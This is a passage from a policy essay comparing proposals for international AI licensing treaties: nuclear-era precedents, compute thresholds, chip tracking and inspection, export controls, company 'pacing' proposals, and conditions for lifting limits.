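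**Civilian value.** Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an international body could have bought the mines with little disruption, but AI is already in everyday use. Safe and dangerous activities would also be harder to separate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Drug discovery would fail the consultants' test for a safe activity because its safety depends on what the operator intends. An AI authority would have to accept more risk than the consultants did or license a great deal of ordinary work.

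The consultants thought the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, though Oppenheimer argued otherwise. The Soviet Union built one a little over three years after the report. Leaders in AI may be more realistic, since competitors have often matched a new model within months. A government that is unsure of winning has more reason to accept limits, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that limits would be easiest to agree on before anyone gets far ahead.

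The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities. A future technology may give no such warning before governments have to decide, as an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out.

### Non-proliferation, verification or monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider three main ways for states to govern military uses of advanced AI by agreement. They also discuss a fourth outcome, in which one country gets so far ahead that it dominates.

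Non-proliferation would follow the NPT. A few powers would keep the technology, agree on how to use it, and give everyone else some of the benefits. This approach has the strongest precedent and would not require the great powers to open their own programmes to inspectors. But it would not stop those powers from racing one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another warhead was worth little, and they could agree to limit the number. If each better AI model continued to bring a military advantage, the powers that kept the technology would have no similar point at which to stop.

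Verification would limit what everyone may develop, including the great powers. In the stricter version, nobody could carry out a large training run without an international body's approval, which is the closest of these options to an international licence. The limits would have to leave enough time to detect and stop a violation. If inspectors need two months to discover a forbidden project and governments need another three to stop it, the limits must keep every country more than five months away from a decisive advantage. Nobody knows how to measure how far a country is from such an advantage in AI.

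Emery-Xu and colleagues find no case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and some of the states that agreed to it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke the ban on a large scale. The United States left a treaty restricting missile defences when those defences began to look workable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample, because five powers agreed to limit their battleships. But battleships are hard to hide, and the same navies went on to build more cruisers.

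An international monopoly on AI development would revive the 1946 idea. It would need less intrusive monitoring than a verification regime, since inspectors would look for forbidden equipment instead of judging how each country used it. AI may also tend towards monopoly anyway because of large developers' cost advantages, which was not true of nuclear weapons. But the original plan failed, and a state that captured the international body would gain enormous power. Poorer countries would have particular reason to distrust such a body.

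Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to choose. The answer depends on whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without having the technology, whether AI leads to weapons that nobody can defend against, whether the temptation to take risks declines as models improve, and whether anyone can build verification that rival governments trust. They consider non-proliferation the most feasible option, though it may not be enough. It would not require an international licence, and the United States already practises a version of it, without a treaty, by restricting exports of advanced chips.

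## Proposals for an international AI licence and how it could be enforced

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but not what the buyers train with them. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed international bodies that would also control training, usually by requiring developers to get permission for large models.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulators meet common standards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a ban on training AI with more than a fixed amount of compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency and a separate agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that fail its checks. *International Agreements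 on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would rely on AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that several countries already have. The most drastic design is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it under present conditions.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who gives it | Penalty |
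|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Models above about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and large data centres | National regulators in certified countries | Uncertified countries lose trade in AI products and chips |
| Miotti | Models from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations; larger ones banned | National regulators, until states create an agency | Left to each state, with reports to the UN Security Council |
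| Belfield | Frontier models, at first those above about 10²⁶ operations | National regulators, monitored by an International AI Agency | No more advanced chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold that the safety institutes would set | AI safety institutes | The government must pause the model's development |
| MIRI's draft | Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations; larger ones banned | International Superintelligence Agency | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

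Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Trager and colleagues would have required a licence for such a model. Miotti and MIRI would have banned it, because it used 20 times their limit. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025.

The five proposals would require a permit for any AI development they allow. None of them caps the number of developers or total compute, so there would be no concessions to allocate. None depends on royalties either. Member states would fund the Superintelligence Agency through dues based on their UN contributions. Some of the proposals call for spreading the benefits of AI more widely, but they treat this as a reason for countries to join or leave it to later negotiations.

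### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues use civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits governments, but it does not license pilots. Other countries may turn away aircraft from a country whose oversight is poor. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, can stop all of a country's airlines from operating in the United States.

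In the AI version, each country would pass its own licensing laws. A developer would need one licence for the firm, based on its security and past conduct, and another for each large model. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The international organisation would certify countries that had such laws and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

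A country might have to write these trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. This would address a common weakness of sanctions. Governments usually have to agree to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave that to others. With the bans already in law, violators would be punished unless governments agreed to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could fall apart if a country with an important market left, because others might then drop their bans too.

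A state that sponsors a seabed miner has a similar duty to supervise the company, but no one audits how well it does so, and the Authority deals directly with the company. Under country certification, the international body would examine the government and might never deal with the company. The Authority needs a direct contract with the company because it allocates mining sites. An AI organisation would have no sites to allocate, so it could leave the paperwork to national regulators.

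Certification would also address a weakness of sponsorship, which is that a mining company can choose a small country with little capacity to supervise it. The Metals Company has two such sponsors. Under certification, a small country could still host an AI developer, but its regulator would have to pass an audit. A country that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor the developer instead. The scheme looks weaker for large countries. Auditors could easily fail Nauru, but they seem unlikely to fail the United States, because trade bans would have little effect without the American market.

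### Licensing the training run

Belfield proposes that international inspectors examine both data centres and governments. National regulators would begin by requiring notice of large training runs. Later they might require approval before training and again before release, and the International AI Agency would check that they all upheld the same standards. Countries that passed could import advanced chips in bulk. A country that failed could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because each new generation makes older chips uncompetitive.

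Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency would be easier to negotiate but would leave out one of the two countries with the most frontier developers. Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential.

A permit also needs a test that applicants can pass or fail. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, public auditors with access to a model's internal workings would test it at intervals during development, while accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If a safety institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the work. But as the British institute has acknowledged, current tests cannot certify that a model is safe. A model that fails to help with a dangerous task during testing might do so later if someone finds a better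 way to prompt it.

The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Most models will probably pass if regulators must prove danger, but perhaps none will if developers must prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues describe both views. Luca Righetti, a researcher who assumes that regulators will have to make the case, wants tests that would persuade any policymaker, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil put the burden on developers, as in other dangerous industries, but accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A compromise is the safety case, in which the developer uses whatever evidence it has to argue that the risk is below a set limit. This seems more workable than either extreme, provided the regulator can tell whether the argument is sound.

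MIRI's draft avoids much of this difficulty by banning large models. For medium-sized training runs, a government would send the agency all the training code in advance. A run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, much as 60 days of silence normally counts as approval at the International Seabed Authority, but the agency could keep extending its deadline. A two-thirds vote of its 15-member council could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no veto. Baruch wanted roughly the same rule for punishing atomic violations, but the Soviet Union refused.

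The draft would also permit any member to attack a data centre in any country, member or not, as a last resort to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. The reasoning is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. This threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons. In a related MIRI report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their plan around a coalition led by those two countries, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

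### What inspectors could find

An authority that licenses AI training has to know who is training without a licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into monitoring the chips an authority knows about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

They think monitoring known chips is feasible because inspectors can be in the building. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the inspectors still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off.

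New chips are also fairly easy to track. Production has bottlenecks at ASML and TSMC, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Belfield suggests that a useful register of chips could begin with reports from six companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check such a register, including video inspections and short-notice requests for a buyer to return specific chips. Suppose a buyer has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who asks for 30 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was sold (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the buyer had sold only 100, the chance would fall to 26%. A government would still have to act on any violation these checks found.

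Hidden chips are the main problem for enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but found the buildings housing only about 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Even so, satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power around 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

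The next table shows what smaller hidden sites could do, based on the assumptions in MIRI's draft about how fast an H100 runs in practice.

| Hidden H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 23 days |

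MIRI's draft would require governments to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days. Sixteen chips use about as much power as five or six electric kettles. A site with 10,000 chips, which is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find, could carry out a banned run in little more than a day. A higher limit would be much easier to police. If the ban began at 10²⁷ operations, as in MacAskill's proposal for a joint project, the same site would need more than three years to break it. A strict limit may therefore be less effective than it looks, unless people inside the hidden project report it. The draft would offer informants asylum and let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in any one country.

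Electricity use helps to find a data centre but is a poor guide to what its chips are doing, since weather forecasting can use a lot of power too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites programs that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the customer is not trying to hide it. But if 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and a program misclassified 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

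Ansari rates 20 technical methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least ready. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, which would count its operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had one. By then chip production may be less concentrated, and manufacturers outside the treaty might leave the meters out. Existing laws in the United States and Europe have relied on developers to report their own compute.

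Researchers are also looking for methods that do not require rivals to trust each other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that inspectors would have far fewer devices to check. An authority set up today would still have to rely mainly on people visiting declared data centres.

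### Reaching chips in other countries

The United States already uses its control over chips to regulate data centres abroad. Chinese developers had been renting NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The rule needs no treaty because the United States attaches the condition to the chips. A foreign operator could presumably ignore the rule for a while, but it would risk losing access to the next generation of chips.

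The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If those figures are right, the rule would considerably delay a capable developer but not stop it.

An international authority could attach conditions to chips in the same way, which would let it regulate developers that own no chips. This would be harder than the American government's task of establishing whether a customer is Chinese, because the authority would need to know what each customer was training. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies, as Ansari points out, so the companies would have to share their records.

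### Secrets, property and moving abroad

Inspectors may need to see training methods that AI developers guard closely. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons ban because they feared losing trade secrets.

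One solution is for each developer's home regulator to do the inspecting. Another is to let foreign inspectors check randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering without reading what is on them. Both protect secrets but make the findings somewhat harder for rivals to trust. American officials may not trust a Chinese regulator's assurance about a Chinese developer, or vice versa. MIRI's proposed agency would see everything, which would reassure rivals more but also make the agency an attractive target for spies.

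Property rights seem a smaller obstacle. MIRI's draft would leave large data centres where they are, under their current owners. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the US government took the chips, the Constitution would require compensation. American law also allows close supervision of private businesses. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But a developer that had borrowed billions for a training run could lose most of its investment if the authority refused permission, even though nobody had taken its property. Such a developer would have good reason to fight the treaty in Congress.

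A developer might also move to a country outside the regime, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. Engineers and model weights can move quickly, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The haven would also need a continuing supply of chips. The threat of moving is therefore fairly weak if the chip-making countries belong to the regime, and serious if they do not.

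### Better methods and released weights

More efficient training weakens any limit on compute. If efficiency gains cut the compute needed to train a given model tenfold every two years, a model as capable as GPT-4 would need only 2 × 10²³ operations after four years. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could then train it in about five months.

The usual reply is to lower the limit over time. Miotti would have governments review it at least once a year, while the head of the agency MIRI proposes could make changes that take effect immediately and last 30 days. But each reduction brings more developers under the rules and requires inspectors to find smaller sites.

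MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or easier to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors would be helped by the large amount of compute often needed to test ideas and by the small number of people able to advance the frontier. It also expects AI to automate much of this research, leaving fewer researchers to interview and making a ban harder to verify. The ban would greatly harm science. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have to prevent people from publishing or teaching banned findings, and the agency could interview researchers and track where they work. The United States has restricted atomic research by law since 1946, but far more people know how to train AI models now than knew how to build a bomb then.

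Licensing works poorly once a developer has released a model's weights. MIRI accepts that nobody could stop people from using models already available for download. Its draft would limit how much further anyone could train them, which might prevent large improvements but not every harmful change. A regulator has much more influence before release. Belfield would let it require further tests at that stage, and the licences that Trager and colleagues propose could oblige developers to prevent unauthorised copying. A licensing authority should therefore treat publishing weights as a separate decision from training a model or selling access to it, because only publishing is irreversible.

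If a licensed model is stolen, it may in effect be released. The RAND research organisation defines five levels of security for AI developers, and a company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached that level. An authority could require a certain level of security for a licence, which would be useful even if the rest of the scheme failed. Protecting against a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and companies would probably need their own government's help to do it.

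### Military projects and dependent regulators

Trager and colleagues exclude military AI. They argue that private companies do most frontier development, and that civilian rules are easier to agree on and could later serve as a model for military ones. Miotti would include military projects, as would Scholefield and colleagues. MIRI would also include them, with less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, although it recognises that other countries might consider this unfair.

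A military exemption would be difficult because a general-purpose model can serve an army and a bank equally well, so a government could call a developer's next training run a defence project and remove it from the regime. Countries may still have to accept an exemption to reach any agreement in the near future. If so, they should not expect the agreement to stop an arms race, and might value it mostly for reducing accidents and misuse in the civilian industry.

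Regulators also depend on the companies they oversee. Developers know their own models best and pay higher salaries than governments do. Private auditors want repeat business. The consultants of 1946 worried that atomic inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and AI changes faster than reactors did. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore leave the most sensitive tests to public bodies, and MIRI would give its proposed agency its own research programme. Under either proposal, governments would need to pay experts close to market rates. Otherwise the authority would have to rely on what developers report about themselves, as the seabed authority in Kingston did when it asked contractors whether they had broken the rules and received 21 denials.

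### What the companies propose

Some developers say they want limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for pacing the frontier, or controlling how fast the most capable models advance. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that change over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

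One suggested measure for setting a limit, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of about 8. Developers might need approval to go below a certain perplexity. Unlike a limit on compute, this limit would not become more lenient as training became more efficient, because it applies to the model's performance rather than the compute used to train it. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop when they reach the limit.

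Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious objection for a licensing authority, because the limit would encourage progress that the authority's measure could not detect. An authority could combine perplexity with compute and direct tests of ability, though developers could dispute each added measure too.

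These proposals run at least somewhat against the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a limit on the frontier restricts the leading developers first and lets their competitors catch up. That is a reason not to dismiss them as publicity. An agreement among companies could also begin much sooner than a treaty, but it would not bind a developer that declined to join, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may face antitrust problems. Someone other than the developers would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Governments would be the natural choice, and their approval would amount to some form of permit.

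### When to relax the limits

Limits on AI that nobody could lift would sacrifice much of its benefit, and few governments would agree to them. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies the conditions for ending its restrictions once they have achieved their purpose. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

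Finke compares several possible conditions for lifting the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare to race as soon as it arrived. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that larger models are safe, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose. Scientific progress on safety would be the most accurate test, but experts do not agree on how much is enough, and governments may not want a panel of scientists to decide for them.

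Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for another two years or let them end.

A government could also withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is short for a treaty and would need to be shorter still if construction became faster. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build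 frontier AI.

The five-year term seems to favour development, because a government that wanted the limits gone could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The seabed default mostly has the opposite effect, since each delay to the rules helps opponents of mining. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase, which would make it harder for a single government to obstruct the decision. The United States and China would both insist on being in that group.
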